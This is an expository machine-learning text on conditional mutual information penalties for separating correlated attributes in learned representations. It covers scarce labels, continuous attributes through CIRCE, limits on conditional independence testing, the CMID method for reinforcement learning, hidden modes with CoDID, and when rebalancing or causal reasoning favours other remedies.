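In the digit and face experiments, every training image had a label for both attributes, and each label had only two possible values. The CMI penalty uses those labels to form its groups, so the method has to change if most or all labels are missing, or if an attribute such as height has a different value for nearly every person. Funke and colleagues ran one experiment with few labels and left continuous attributes to future work. Other researchers have proposed methods for continuous attributes and for data without labels.

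### Training with few labels

An image's labels determine which parts of each objective it can contribute to:

| Labels on the image | Prediction losses | MI penalty | CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Yes | Both terms |
| "Male" only | "Male" | Yes | Term given "male" |
| "Smiling" only | "Smiling" | Yes | Term given "smiling" |
| Neither | None | Yes | None |

The algorithm can estimate the term conditioned on "male" without the label "smiling", because the encoder computes z1 and z2 from the photograph alone. The algorithm takes the images of men in a minibatch (the small set of images used in one training step) and combines each man's z1 with another man's z2. It then does the same for the women.

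Each label helps its own subspace in two ways. For example, a "smiling" label trains the readout for smiling and also lets the penalty detect traces of a beard in z2, as in the linear problem, where only the constraint conditioned on s2 detected traces of s1 in z2. Images without labels are useful only for the MI penalty, which has the wrong objective when the attributes are correlated.

Funke and colleagues started from the 10,260 training faces with a correlation of 0.8 and reduced the number of labels per attribute to 5,130, 2,565, 1,026 and 513. At 5,130 labels, by their count, a quarter of the images had both labels, a quarter had only the first, a quarter had only the second and a quarter had none. These are the shares one gets by choosing the images for each attribute independently. If the same holds at the other levels, the numbers of images are roughly:

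| Labels per attribute | Both labels | One label | No label | Both labels and a rare combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,260 | 10,260 | 0 | 0 | 1,026 |
| 5,130 | 2,565 | 5,130 | 2,565 | 257 |
| 2,565 | 641 | 3,848 | 5,771 | 64 |
| 1,026 | 103 | 1,847 | 8,311 | 10 |
| 513 | 26 | 975 | 9,260 | 3 |

At the lowest level, only two or three images in the whole training set are known to show a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. A method that gives rare combinations more weight could apply that weight only to those few images. The CMI penalty can use more of the rare images because it doesn't require identifying them. About 51 of the 513 faces with a "smiling" label show a rare combination, and all of them are included in the shuffling, although most have no label for sex.

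Under correlation shift, the CMI penalty did better than both the supervised baseline and the MI penalty as the labels became fewer. As with the digits, Funke and colleagues show the accuracies only in a graph, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The graph shows averages over three runs with 68% confidence intervals, about one standard error to either side. With so few runs, a 95% interval would be more than three times as wide.

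The experiment was also easier than a real application would be. Funke and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 passes through the data instead of 200 and adapted the minibatch size to the number of labels. They otherwise kept the settings of the fully labelled experiment, including learning rates chosen by accuracy on labelled validation data. Someone with only 513 labels per attribute would have to set some of them aside to choose the learning rate.

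Another option is to predict the missing labels with a classifier, but label errors gradually turn the CMI penalty into the MI penalty. Suppose z1 is exactly "male" and z2 is exactly "smiling", the two have correlation 0.8, and 10% of the "male" labels used for grouping are wrong at random. Each group then contains some people of the other sex, and the CMI between these perfect subspaces is 0.21 bits instead of zero. With 4% wrong labels, about the error rate estimated earlier for "smiling" in CelebA, it is 0.09 bits. With 50% wrong labels, the grouping is random and the CMI equals the full MI of 0.53 bits.

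A classifier trained without a penalty errs most on rare combinations of attributes, so its guesses would be least reliable for the images that matter most. Hu and Chen also condition on estimated labels, which are cluster labels for unannotated kinds of example.

Funke and colleagues call their experiment weakly supervised, a term that can also refer to training on pairs or groups of images. The weakly supervised models of Träuble and colleagues use image pairs, which don't need factor labels but do require someone to know how the two images are related. Success with pairs is therefore not evidence that a method works with a few ordinary labels, and vice versa.

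The two kinds of supervision overlap, because shuffling only requires knowing that the images in a group share a value. Groups of photographs known to show people of the same sex could in principle replace the "male" labels in the penalty. Two photographs of the same man would not be enough, because he has the same beard in both. Swapping blocks between them would leave any trace of the beard in z2 unchanged, so the discriminator could not detect it.

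### Why exact grouping fails for continuous attributes

CMI is defined for continuous attributes, but Funke and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffling works only for discrete ones. If s1 is foot length measured precisely, no two people in a minibatch have the same value, so each group contains one person and there is nobody to swap with.

The simplest remedy is to divide foot length into ranges, but people within a range still differ. In the earlier linear problem, with a correlation of 0.8 between the attributes and a noise variance of 0.1, the correct subspaces z1 = x1 and z2 = x2 have a correlation of 0.73 over the whole population. If we split people at the average into "short" and "long" feet, the correlation within each half is still 0.51, although it should be zero for perfectly separated attributes. It falls to 0.21 in a range one standard deviation wide around the average, and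 to 0.07 in a range half as wide.

Wide ranges therefore penalise correct subspaces, while narrow ranges leave too few people to shuffle. In a minibatch of 100, a range half a standard deviation wide contains about 20 people if centred on the average, but only about three if centred two standard deviations above it. The method's computation also grows in proportion to the number of attribute values.

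Nearest-neighbour shuffling replaces fixed ranges with a separate group for each person. The algorithm finds the k people with the closest foot lengths and swaps the person's z2 with that of one of them. The groups are wider where data are sparser, so the approximation is worst for people with unusually short or long feet. With 128 people in a minibatch and k = 5, the neighbours of someone with average feet lie within about 0.05 standard deviations, while those of someone two standard deviations from the average are up to about 0.4 away.

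### CIRCE: comparing a subspace with a label

Making minibatches larger would help, but it is expensive. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the problem by doing the conditioning before training begins. Their penalty is called CIRCE, short for Conditional Independence Regression Covariance. It compares the representation of one attribute with the label of another:

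I(z1; s2 | s1) = 0.

For foot length and height, a linear version of the method has three steps:

1. Before training, fit a regression that predicts height from foot length, using a separate set of people for whom both are known.
2. For each person in the training data, subtract the predicted height from the true height. The remainder, r = s2 − 0.8·s1, measures how tall someone is for their foot length.
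3. During training, penalise any covariance between z1 and r.

The supervised baseline in the linear problem puts a weight of 0.81 on the foot reading and 0.14 on the height reading. The covariance of its output with r is 0.14 · (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.05, so the penalty detects the small dependence on height. The separated solution has a covariance of zero.

The regression involves only the two labels, so it stays valid when the encoder changes. Earlier measures of conditional dependence also needed a regression from s1 to the representation, repeated in every minibatch. Daudin's 1980 theorem makes this second regression unnecessary. By the theorem, two variables are conditionally independent if every function of one is uncorrelated with everything in the other that the conditioning variable does not predict.

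The full method also covers nonlinear relationships by using kernels, functions that score how similar two values are and so compare many nonlinear features at once. For each pair of people in the minibatch, CIRCE scores the similarity of their representations, of their foot lengths and of their remainders, and multiplies the three scores. It then averages the products over the pairs. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the quantity that this average estimates is zero if and only if the representation is conditionally independent of the other label.

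The label s2 contains no measurement noise, so comparing z1 with it also avoids the shared noise that made the CMI penalty mix overlapping attributes in the linear problem. If z1 contains β units of s2, its covariance with s2 given s1 is β(1 − c²), which is zero only if β is zero. The constraint therefore leads to the true inverse of the mixing matrix. Pogodin and colleagues do not make this comparison, which assumes a linear encoder and an exact regression.

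However, CIRCE needs both labels for every training image. In the face experiment with 513 labels per attribute, only about 26 images would have both labels, while the shuffling method could use about 1,000 images. CIRCE therefore suits data with continuous and complete labels better than data with scarce ones.

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and the generalised covariance measure (GCM). HSCIC, another kernel measure, needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, two of them in every minibatch. GCM regresses both variables on the conditioning variable and measures the covariance of the residuals. In simulations with one-dimensional variables, all three worked about equally well. When the conditioning variable had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

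They also trained a network to predict the vertical position of simple shapes from dSprites, which was correlated with horizontal position in training. They moved each shape up or down by a random amount without changing its label, so the horizontal position became the less noisy clue. When the relationship between the positions was linear, CIRCE and GCM performed about equally well on uncorrelated data, and both beat HSCIC. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE did best and GCM did poorly, because GCM checks only for linear dependence on the distracting label.

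The last test used photographs of 28 people from the Extended Yale-B dataset. A pretrained image model with extra layers had to estimate the camera pose without relying on the direction of the light. CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC on shifted data, but only when each method used its best penalty weight, and no one could identify that weight without shifted data.

### What the hardness of testing implies

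When the condition is continuous, checking a trained model is harder than penalising it. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no useful test of conditional independence is valid for all continuous distributions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, then at any sample size it is no more likely to detect a real dependence than a test that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

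*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a number C that has many decimal places. Two variables, A and B, each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. Their correlation is about 0.89, even among people with nearly identical values of C. Yet A and B are independent once C is known exactly, because C contains the digit they share. For any real conditional dependence, a similar construction produces conditionally independent data that the test cannot tell apart from it.

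The theorem does not apply to a discrete condition. When the condition is "male" or "smiling", a tester can check for dependence within each of the two groups and combine the results, so the theorem does not affect the checks for the face model.

For continuous attributes, the theorem means that every test has to assume something about the data. Tests usually assume smoothness, for example that people whose feet differ by a tenth of a millimetre have nearly the same distribution of heights. This assumption is reasonable for body measurements, and both nearest-neighbour shuffling and kernel regression depend on it.

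He and colleagues find that, in practice, false alarms in such tests come mainly from error in the regressions, not from hidden digits. If the tester knew the exact conditional averages, a valid test with real power would exist, but estimates of those averages improve slowly as data is added. For CIRCE, even in favourable cases, the error from the regression shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

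A poor regression can also cause training to mix attributes. In the linear version of CIRCE, if the estimated slope is 0.7 when the true slope is 0.8, an encoder that brings the covariance to zero has to subtract 0.23 units of height for every unit of foot length. This puts a small amount of height into a subspace that would otherwise have none. A slope error of 0.1 is typical with about 36 pairs of labels. With 1,000 pairs, the typical error is about 0.02, and the encoder subtracts about 0.05 units of height per unit of foot length.

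More label pairs may be easy to obtain, because the regression doesn't need images. A survey of foot lengths and heights would be enough, if the two are related in the same way as in the training data. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, recommend using such extra pairs for tests as well, since a more accurate regression causes fewer false alarms.

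CIRCE may still be useful as a penalty. A penalty only has to push the encoder in a useful direction, whereas a test has to keep its false alarm rate below a stated level. He et al. describe CIRCE as useful in training but generally a much worse test than the kernel method it derives from. With continuous attributes, a tester should therefore give more weight to errors on data where the correlation has changed than to a dependence test on the subspaces.

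### Using the past in place of labels

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may see only images, with no labels for the positions, sizes or colours in them. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) adapts the CMI penalty to this setting. Its method, CMID, conditions on what the agent saw and did a moment earlier.

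Let s1(t) and s2(t) be two properties of the scene at time t, and let z1(t) and z2(t) be the features that should represent them. The agent's last action, a(t−1), can affect both properties, which creates a path between the features:

z1(t) ← s1(t) ← a(t−1) → s2(t) → z2(t).

Conditioning on the action blocks this path. But the agent chose that action based on both earlier features, so conditioning on it makes z1(t−1) and z2(t−1) dependent, just as sorting faces by whether their two labels agree made sex and smiling dependent. Also conditioning on z1(t−1) blocks this second path. Blocking every path through the past requires conditioning on all earlier values of z1 and all earlier actions.

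Conditioning on the earlier feature z1(t−1) is harder to justify from the graph when the correlation exists from the start of an episode (one attempt at the task). If blue objects tend to be long, the link between colour and length does not pass through the agent's actions or its earlier features. Conditioning on z1(t−1) can block that path only to the extent that z1(t−1) reveals the colour. An accurate z1(t−1) therefore substitutes for the missing label.

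The full history is too large to condition on. Dunion and colleagues represent each image by 56 features, so by their formula the condition would contain more than 5,600 numbers after 100 steps. They therefore use only the latest feature value and the latest action, which no longer guarantees conditional independence. Correlations that span several time steps, as in a moving background, may remain. On the one task where they tried two or three earlier steps, the agent learned more slowly.

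CMID treats each of the 56 features as its own subspace and penalises each one's dependence on the other 55. It has no readouts and no subspaces assigned in advance. Because the conditions are continuous, it uses nearest-neighbour shuffling with k = 5. This made training 67% longer on average.

### Results on control tasks

Dunion and colleagues tested CMID on four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control problems. Each robot came in two versions, A and B, which differed in details such as limb length and needed different movements. In training, version A was blue in 95% of episodes and version B was green in 95%, a correlation of 0.9 between version and colour. The test either reversed the correlation or removed it.

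They added CMID to SVEA, a learning algorithm that already alters its training images to make the agent more robust. The other baselines were DrQ, which also alters images; CURL, which trains the encoder to recognise altered versions of the same image; and TED, which separates features but assumes that they are independent. The table shows the zero-shot return, the total reward immediately after the change and before any further learning, out of a possible 1,000. The values are averages over five training runs, with standard errors for SVEA and CMID:

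| Task | Test correlation | SVEA | Best of the other baselines | SVEA with CMID | Gain over SVEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Reversed | 233 ± 25 | 577 (TED) | 746 ± 78 | 220% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | None | 372 ± 21 | 667 (TED) | 879 ± 12 | 137% |
| Walk | Reversed | 461 ± 51 | 543 (TED) | 794 ± 36 | 72% |
| Walk | None | 652 ± 34 | 653 (DrQ) | 815 ± 30 | 25% |
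| Spin an object with a finger | Reversed | 634 ± 123 | 843 (DrQ) | 940 ± 19 | 48% |
| Spin an object with a finger | None | 680 ± 98 | 872 (DrQ) | 953 ± 16 | 40% |
| Stand on one leg | Reversed | 686 ± 171 | 624 (TED) | 826 ± 16 | 20% |
| Stand on one leg | None | 527 ± 182 | 643 (TED) | 816 ± 37 | 55% |

Dunion and colleagues report an average gain of 77%, which matches the plain average of the last column. Without the pole task, the average gain is 43%. Against the best baseline in each row, including SVEA, CMID's average gain is 25%. The smallest gain over SVEA, 20% for standing on one leg with reversed colours, is less than one standard error of SVEA's result. CMID still had the highest average return in all eight comparisons, and it improved performance during training, where the rare combinations are hard to learn.

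Further experiments on the pole task suggest that the conditioning matters, since the same penalty without it did worse both in training and after the shift. CMID also continued to perform well as the share of common combinations rose, until that share reached 99%. Even then, it did better than SVEA. When Dunion and colleagues tested 216 colours that the agent had never seen, the average return was 692 with CMID and 220 without it.

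They also adapted the method of Funke and colleagues by giving it the true properties of the scene as labels. This version did worse than CMID, which they attribute to the added complexity of using those properties and training a classifier for each. Since the labelled version also had to learn more tasks at once, the result does not show that labels are useless.

All these experiments used the robot's colour as the misleading clue. Colour stays constant during an episode, so the previous image shows it almost as well as a label would. This makes colour a favourable case for conditioning on a single earlier step. CMID also needs a sequence of images, so it cannot replace missing labels in a collection of unrelated portraits such as CelebA.

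## When one attribute value covers several kinds of example

Complete and correct labels can still be too coarse for the CMI penalty. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a coloured digit is even or odd. The label "even" covers 2s, 4s and 8s. If each digit has its own usual colour, digit and colour stay correlated within the even and odd groups, so the CMI penalty has the same problem within each group that the MI penalty has over the whole dataset.

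Hu and Chen call a cluster of similar examples within one attribute value a mode, such as the 8s within "even". A hidden correlation is a correlation between one attribute's modes and another attribute. The strength of this correlation is I(m1; s2 | s1), where s1 is the first attribute, m1 is its mode, and s2 is the other attribute.

The main example comes from activity recognition with motion sensors, where the second attribute is the user. "Walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and a brisk walk looks much like running. If one user rarely walks briskly in the training data, the classifier can learn to treat any energetic movement by that user as running. It will then mistake brisk walking for running if the user takes it up.

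### A correlation that the labels barely show

The coloured digits that Hu and Chen used for testing show how well such a correlation can hide. They took equal numbers of five digits and made nine in ten examples of each digit the same colour. The shares of the training data were:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (even) | 2% | 18% |
| 4 (even) | 18% | 2% |
| 2 (even) | 2% | 18% |
| 3 (odd) | 18% | 2% |
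| 9 (odd) | 2% | 18% |
| All even digits | 22% | 38% |
| All odd digits | 20% | 20% |

No combination of parity and colour is rare. The two labels have a correlation of only 0.13, ignoring its sign, and share about 0.01 bits. Within the parity groups, however, digit and colour share 0.50 bits. (These figures follow from the table and are not in the paper.)

Colour alone would not change the best guess, which is "even" for both red and blue digits. It becomes useful once the classifier can also see part of the shape. If a partly covered digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 based on its shape, and it is blue, then it is an 8 with 90% probability. If the colours are swapped when the classifier is used, that guess is wrong 90% of the time.

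The test sets described earlier would not reveal this, because they fix only the shares of the four label combinations. Resampling the images until parity and colour are uncorrelated still leaves nearly all the 8s blue.

### What the penalty has to remove

Hu and Chen illustrate the conflict with two modes and a binary second attribute. With 8 and 4 as the modes and colour as the second attribute, the shares within one group are:

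| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Independence would make every share 25%, so digit and colour have an MI of

0.75 · log2(0.375/0.25) + 0.25 · log2(0.125/0.25) ≈ 0.439 − 0.250 ≈ 0.19 bits.

If z1 identifies the digit and z2 identifies the colour, the two subspaces share at least these 0.19 bits within the group. The CMI penalty demands zero, so the encoder has to blur either the digit or the colour. The general statement extends Proposition 3.1 of the 2022 paper to modes:

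If I(m1; s2 | s1) > 0 and I(z1; z2 | s1) = 0, then I(z1; m1) < H(m1) or I(z2; s2) < H(s2).

Hu and Chen adapt the proof by Funke and colleagues. The shorter proof, which uses the data-processing inequality, also works for the groups. If z1 determines the mode and z2 determines the second attribute, then I(m1; s2 | s1) ≤ I(z1; z2 | s1).

The proposition is about losing the mode, but the constraint does not have to reduce accuracy on clear images. A z1 that contained only the label "even" or "odd" would be constant within each group, so it would share no information with z2 there, and it would still predict parity perfectly.

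With noisy images, z1 can be correlated with colour among the even digits even if it depends on shape alone. Suppose that z1 records whether a digit is clearly even or doubtful, and that 40% of the 8s but only 10% of the 4s look doubtful, because a partly covered 8 resembles a 3. In the group above, 65% of the doubtful digits are then blue, compared with 45% of the clear ones, so the penalty would push the encoder to change z1.

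The encoder could also satisfy the constraint exactly in a worse way, by recording whether each digit has its usual colour. This feature is independent of colour within the group because it is true of 75% of the red digits and 75% of the blue ones. But it mixes shape with colour, and its meaning depends on the training correlation.

### The comparison on seven datasets

Hu and Chen presented their method, CoDID (Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative mode Discovery), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They compared it with 14 other methods, including the supervised baseline, and trained each model from five random starting points.

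Three of the seven datasets consist of images. The first contains the coloured digits, and the second contains red and blue clothes from Fashion-MNIST, which the classifier has to sort into "sporty" (sneakers, pullovers and shirts) and "chic" (sandals, dresses, bags and ankle boots). Irregular patches cover part of each digit and garment. The third contains dogs of 20 breeds, ten "working" and ten "pet", which Hu and Chen cut out of photographs and placed in living rooms or forests. In all three sets the colour or background depends on the mode, and the test data keep, remove or reverse this dependence.

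The other four datasets are time series with natural correlations and unknown modes. Three contain phone accelerometer readings of people walking, sitting or climbing stairs, and the fourth contains vibration measurements from machine bearings. Their test data come from users or operating conditions absent from training.

The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with reversed correlations for the images:

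| Dataset | Supervised baseline | MI penalty | CMI penalty | Best of the 14 | CoDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 79.2 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 77.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Dog images | 55.6 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| UCI-HAR (activity) | 71.2 | 74.9 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| RealWorld (activity) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| HHAR (activity) | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
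| MFD (bearing faults) | 72.7 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

On all three image sets, the CMI penalty scores within two points of the MI penalty. The theory predicts this for the digits, because the parity labels explain almost none of the correlation, so conditioning on them changes little.

On coloured MNIST, the model with the CMI penalty did no better than always answering "even", which would score 60%. It was already far behind the baseline without any shift, at 70.9% against 95.4%. The penalty did make the subspaces share less information on uncorrelated data (0.24 against 0.41 for the baseline), but it also removed information about the attributes, and the error in predicting them from the subspaces rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

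The clothing results show a different problem. Without a shift, the model trained with the CMI penalty was only four points less accurate than the baseline (91.9% against 95.8%), but reversing the correlation lowered its accuracy by 30 points and the baseline's by 18. The penalised model apparently relied on colour more than the baseline did. A feature such as "has its usual colour" could explain this, but blurring the modes does not explain it by itself.

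The dog image results provide little evidence about the CMI penalty. Both models performed close to chance, and the 2.6-point gap between them is small compared with the standard deviation of 8.2 points for the model trained with the penalty.

On the time series, the CMI penalty gained 6.1 points over the baseline on bearing faults and stayed within a point of it on the three activity datasets. But these tests involve a different kind of change. A new user brings movements that the encoder has never seen, and nobody has set the correlation between users and modes to a known value.

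The collapse on digits may not be typical. Hu and Chen built these images to contain modes, with a strong hidden correlation and almost no correlation between the labels, which is close to the worst case for the CMI penalty. The penalty helped in the CelebA experiment, where the labels themselves were strongly correlated.

Hu and Chen also ran all the competing methods themselves. They gave every method the same encoder and decoder design but describe an automated search for good settings only for CoDID. Funke and colleagues found with the MI penalty that training against a discriminator can be sensitive to such settings.

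One of the paper's toy experiments suggests that training was part of the problem. It has four attributes, each controlling one coordinate of the input. Two of the attributes have modes that alternate along their coordinate, with one value at positions 0, 2 and 4 and the other at 1, 3 and 5. The fourth attribute has no modes, and the baseline predicted it with 99.9% accuracy. With the CMI penalty, that accuracy fell to 52.5%, even without a shift.

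Hu and Chen attribute this to a hidden correlation between the fourth attribute and the modes of the first. But if each of the four subspaces contained only its own label, the model would satisfy every constraint and predict every label correctly. The penalty allowed that solution, so training must have failed to find it. A practitioner would see the loss whatever its cause, but better training might reduce it.

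### Conditioning on clusters

If the digit were known, the remedy would be simple. The hidden correlation creates a path between the subspaces that runs through the mode:

z1 ← m1 ← common cause → s2 → z2.

Conditioning on the digit blocks this path, but conditioning on "even" does not, so the right constraint is I(z1; z2 | m1) = 0. CoDID needs only one such constraint because it is designed to clean only z1, the subspace of the attribute with modes.

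Mode labels are usually missing, so CoDID estimates them during training:

1. Train the encoder without a penalty at first. Besides predicting the attributes, it has to support a decoder that reconstructs the input, which encourages it to keep details such as the digit.
2. Cluster the z1 values separately within each attribute value. The clustering method, a Dirichlet process Gaussian mixture, chooses the number of clusters itself by proposing splits and mergers.
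3. Use the clusters as groups for the CMI penalty. The algorithm now swaps z2 only between examples in the same cluster, and a further loss trains z1 to predict the cluster.
4. Learn a weight for each shuffled pair, to limit the damage when a cluster contains several modes.
5. Use the weights to decide which clusters to split, then return to clustering every few passes through the data.

The weights account for the 0.19 bits of mutual information between digit and colour. In a cluster that mixes 8s and 4s in the example's proportions, shuffling produces each combination of digit and colour 25% of the time, so the discriminator can recognise shuffled pairs by their excess of red 8s and blue 4s. Giving these pairs a weight of 0.5, and blue 8s and red 4s a weight of 1.5, restores the true shares of 12.5% and 37.5%. The discriminator then no longer pushes the encoder to blur the digits.

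Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so a small network learns them. The algorithm makes a trial update of the encoder with the current weights, measures how well the new representation predicts the attribute and reconstructs the input, and then adjusts the weights to improve that result.

The learned weights also help separate the modes. In the mixed cluster, an 8 should get a low weight when paired with red and a high weight when paired with blue, and a 4 should show the opposite pattern. A second network is therefore trained to put examples with different weight patterns into different subclusters. In one mixed cluster of coloured digits, this raised the share of correctly assigned examples from 68% to 89%.

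The opposite error, splitting one mode into several clusters, does less damage. If the red 8s and the blue 8s form separate clusters, shuffling within each cluster cannot detect colour in z1, so some colour may remain, but the encoder loses no information it needs. Hu and Chen show on a toy dataset with nine well-separated modes that such clusters move together during training until the algorithm merges them.

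### What CoDID achieves

CoDID had the highest mean accuracy on all seven datasets, beating the best competing method for each by an average of 7.8 points. Without a shift, it was almost as accurate as the baseline, and both scored 95.4% on coloured MNIST. Reversing the correlation still lowered its accuracy by 10 points on the digits, 11 on the clothes and 17 on the dogs, compared with 16, 18 and 25 for the baseline. CoDID avoided a little over a third of the baseline's loss on the first two and about a third on the dogs.

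Hu and Chen tested simpler versions to find out which parts matter. These are the accuracies in per cent, again with reversed correlations for the images, along with the share of coloured digits in the right cluster:

| Version | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion-MNIST | Dog images | UCI-HAR | Digits clustered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster once, before training with the penalty | 79.0 | 77.4 | 64.9 | 83.0 | 71% |
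| Repeat the same clustering (k-means) | 76.5 | 76.6 | 60.5 | 79.4 | 44% |
| Repeat with an automatic number of clusters | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 56% |
| Add learned weights | 79.1 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 83.5 | 58% |
| Add splits guided by the weights (full CoDID) | 85.2 | 84.1 | 68.3 | 86.2 | 82% |

On all seven datasets, repeating k-means, a standard clustering method, did worse than running it once. Poor clusters make the penalty blur the modes, which makes the next clusters worse. The weights alone improve results only slightly on the digits. Most of the gain appears when they also guide the splits.

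The closest comparison with the original CMI penalty is a version that clusters once and omits the loss for predicting clusters. It scored 73.0% on the digits, against 58.5% for grouping by parity, so even rough clusters closed much of the gap to the unpenalised baseline, which scored 79.2%. The penalty was still not worth using there, because the baseline scored higher.

Part of CoDID's advantage probably doesn't come from independence. Training z1 to predict fixed clusters, without any CMI penalty, raised accuracy from 71.2% to 77.6% on UCI-HAR and from 72.7% to 78.4% on bearing faults. On the dog images, CoDID gained almost 13 points over the baseline even though only 26% of the examples were in the right breed cluster, so that gain did not come from recovering the breeds accurately.

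Clustering took only 0.57% of the training time on the clothes. The discriminator takes longer to train, and because CoDID and the ordinary CMI penalty both need one, they were the slowest methods to train. CoDID also had the most parameters of any method and has several more settings to choose.

### How to detect hidden modes

Anyone planning to use the CMI penalty can look for hidden modes before training. Many datasets have finer labels than the task needs, such as the digit, the breed or the camera model. The user can tabulate the second attribute against these labels within each value of the first, then apply a chi-squared test of independence. Few images are needed to detect a correlation as strong as the one between 8s, 4s and colour in the example. Forty images in exactly those proportions give a chi-squared value of 10 and a p-value of about 0.002.

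Without finer labels, the tester has to cluster the examples, and this can cause a false alarm. The features of an ordinary classifier may encode colour, and then some clusters will be just the red and blue versions of one digit. Clustering greyscale copies of the images avoids this. If the second attribute is harder to remove than colour, the tester can look at a few dozen images from each cluster and judge whether the clusters contain different kinds of example or differ only in that attribute.

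A trained model's error can also be a warning sign. Without a correlation shift, the CMI penalty raised the overall error by about two points on the CelebA faces but by more than 24 on coloured MNIST. A large increase without a shift is most suspicious when the labels are nearly uncorrelated, because the penalty should then have little to remove. It may also mean that training went wrong, so it is worth trying other learning rates and a smaller penalty weight first. If the error stays high, breaking it down by cluster and colour will show whether the model confuses particular modes, such as 8s with 3s.

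If the modes matter and someone can label them, using those labels as the groups is safer than estimating the modes. Hu and Chen found that CoDID usually matched a version with the true mode labels, but fell behind it on the clothes once the patches covered about 30% of the image, because the clusters were no longer recognisable. But finer groups leave fewer examples to shuffle within each group. A minibatch of 128 images contains about 26 of each of the five digits, but about six of each of the 20 breeds.

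## Choosing between the CMI penalty and other remedies

A CMI penalty helps only if the correlation it removes is likely to change. Even then, anyone who has both labels for every image could rebalance the training data instead, which doesn't require training a discriminator. Funke and colleagues didn't include rebalancing in their comparison, although in their linear example it leads to the same solution as the conditional constraints. Whether to use the penalty therefore depends on where rebalancing fails and on whether the subspaces themselves matter.

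### Which correlations to remove

On the faces, the supervised baseline was more accurate than the CMI-penalised model until the correlation fell from 0.8 to about 0.62. A user therefore needs some idea of what the correlations will be when the classifier is in use, which can't be learned from a single training set. In fairness applications, a law or policy may determine the choice by forbidding decisions that depend on sex or race. Elsewhere, the user can calculate the correlation for each year, site or group of customers and see how much it varies. Funke and colleagues suggest automating this in future work by using several training environments to identify which correlations shift.

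A correlation that changes can still be useful if its current value is known. In the worked example with one noisy reading, the log-odds contain the term s2 · ln[(1+c)/(1−c)]. If the correlation is c′ when the classifier is used, replacing c with c′ gives the best guess again. At c′ = −0.8, this lowers the error from 49% to 7%, whereas ignoring s2 would lower it only to 16%. Estimating c′ requires recent examples with both labels. With 200 of them, the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.8 extends about 0.08 to either side.

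*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally against keeping only stable relationships. It considers hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome and differ between environments. For instance, a state's economic policy may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. A feature that does not cause the outcome can then help predict it by providing information about the hidden cause.

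The experiments used tabular data on subjects such as food stamps and hospital readmission, and tested the models on environments absent from training. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9% accuracy with only the clearly causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones added, and 77.0% with all features. On the same feature sets, a simple neural network averaged 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%.

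Nearly all of the gain thus came from the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's score by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. This is a good reason not to discard a feature merely because its causal role is uncertain, but it is little help in deciding how to treat a correlation known to be accidental. Moving to another state can also change how the outcome depends on the inputs, so these tests involve more than a correlation shift.

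### The direction of causation

Once a user has decided to remove a correlation, the right independence constraint depends on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a requirement on single inputs. Let f be a classifier that predicts s1, and let s2 be an attribute that should not matter. Write x(a) for the input as it would have been if s2 had had the value a. The classifier is counterfactually invariant if

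f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all values a and a′.

Nobody can photograph the same smile on the same person as a man and as a woman, so this requirement is impossible to check directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived independence conditions that every invariant classifier must meet in ordinary data:

| How the data arose | Example | Condition on f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text, and the classifier predicts the star rating | Independent of s2 given s1 |
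| The input causes the label, and a common cause links s1 and s2 | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the classifier predicts the votes | Independent of s2 |
| The input causes the label, and the selection of data links s1 and s2 | The same votes, in a dataset that includes only some of the reviews | Independent of s2 given s1 |

The last condition also assumes that the link is purely spurious, which roughly means that the part of the input unaffected by s2 contains everything relevant to the label.

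Face images and the linear problem both belong in the first row, because a smile changes the pixels and the linear problem's attributes generate its readings. Conditioning is therefore the right choice for both.

The helpfulness example shows why conditioning can also be wrong. Suppose a review gets many votes either because it covers a useful topic or because it is about a book, and suppose book reviews tend to be positive. A classifier that uses only the topic is invariant to sentiment. Yet among reviews with many votes, one on a less useful topic is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be positive. Conditioning on the votes makes topic and sentiment dependent, so a conditional penalty would penalize this classifier even though it is invariant to sentiment.

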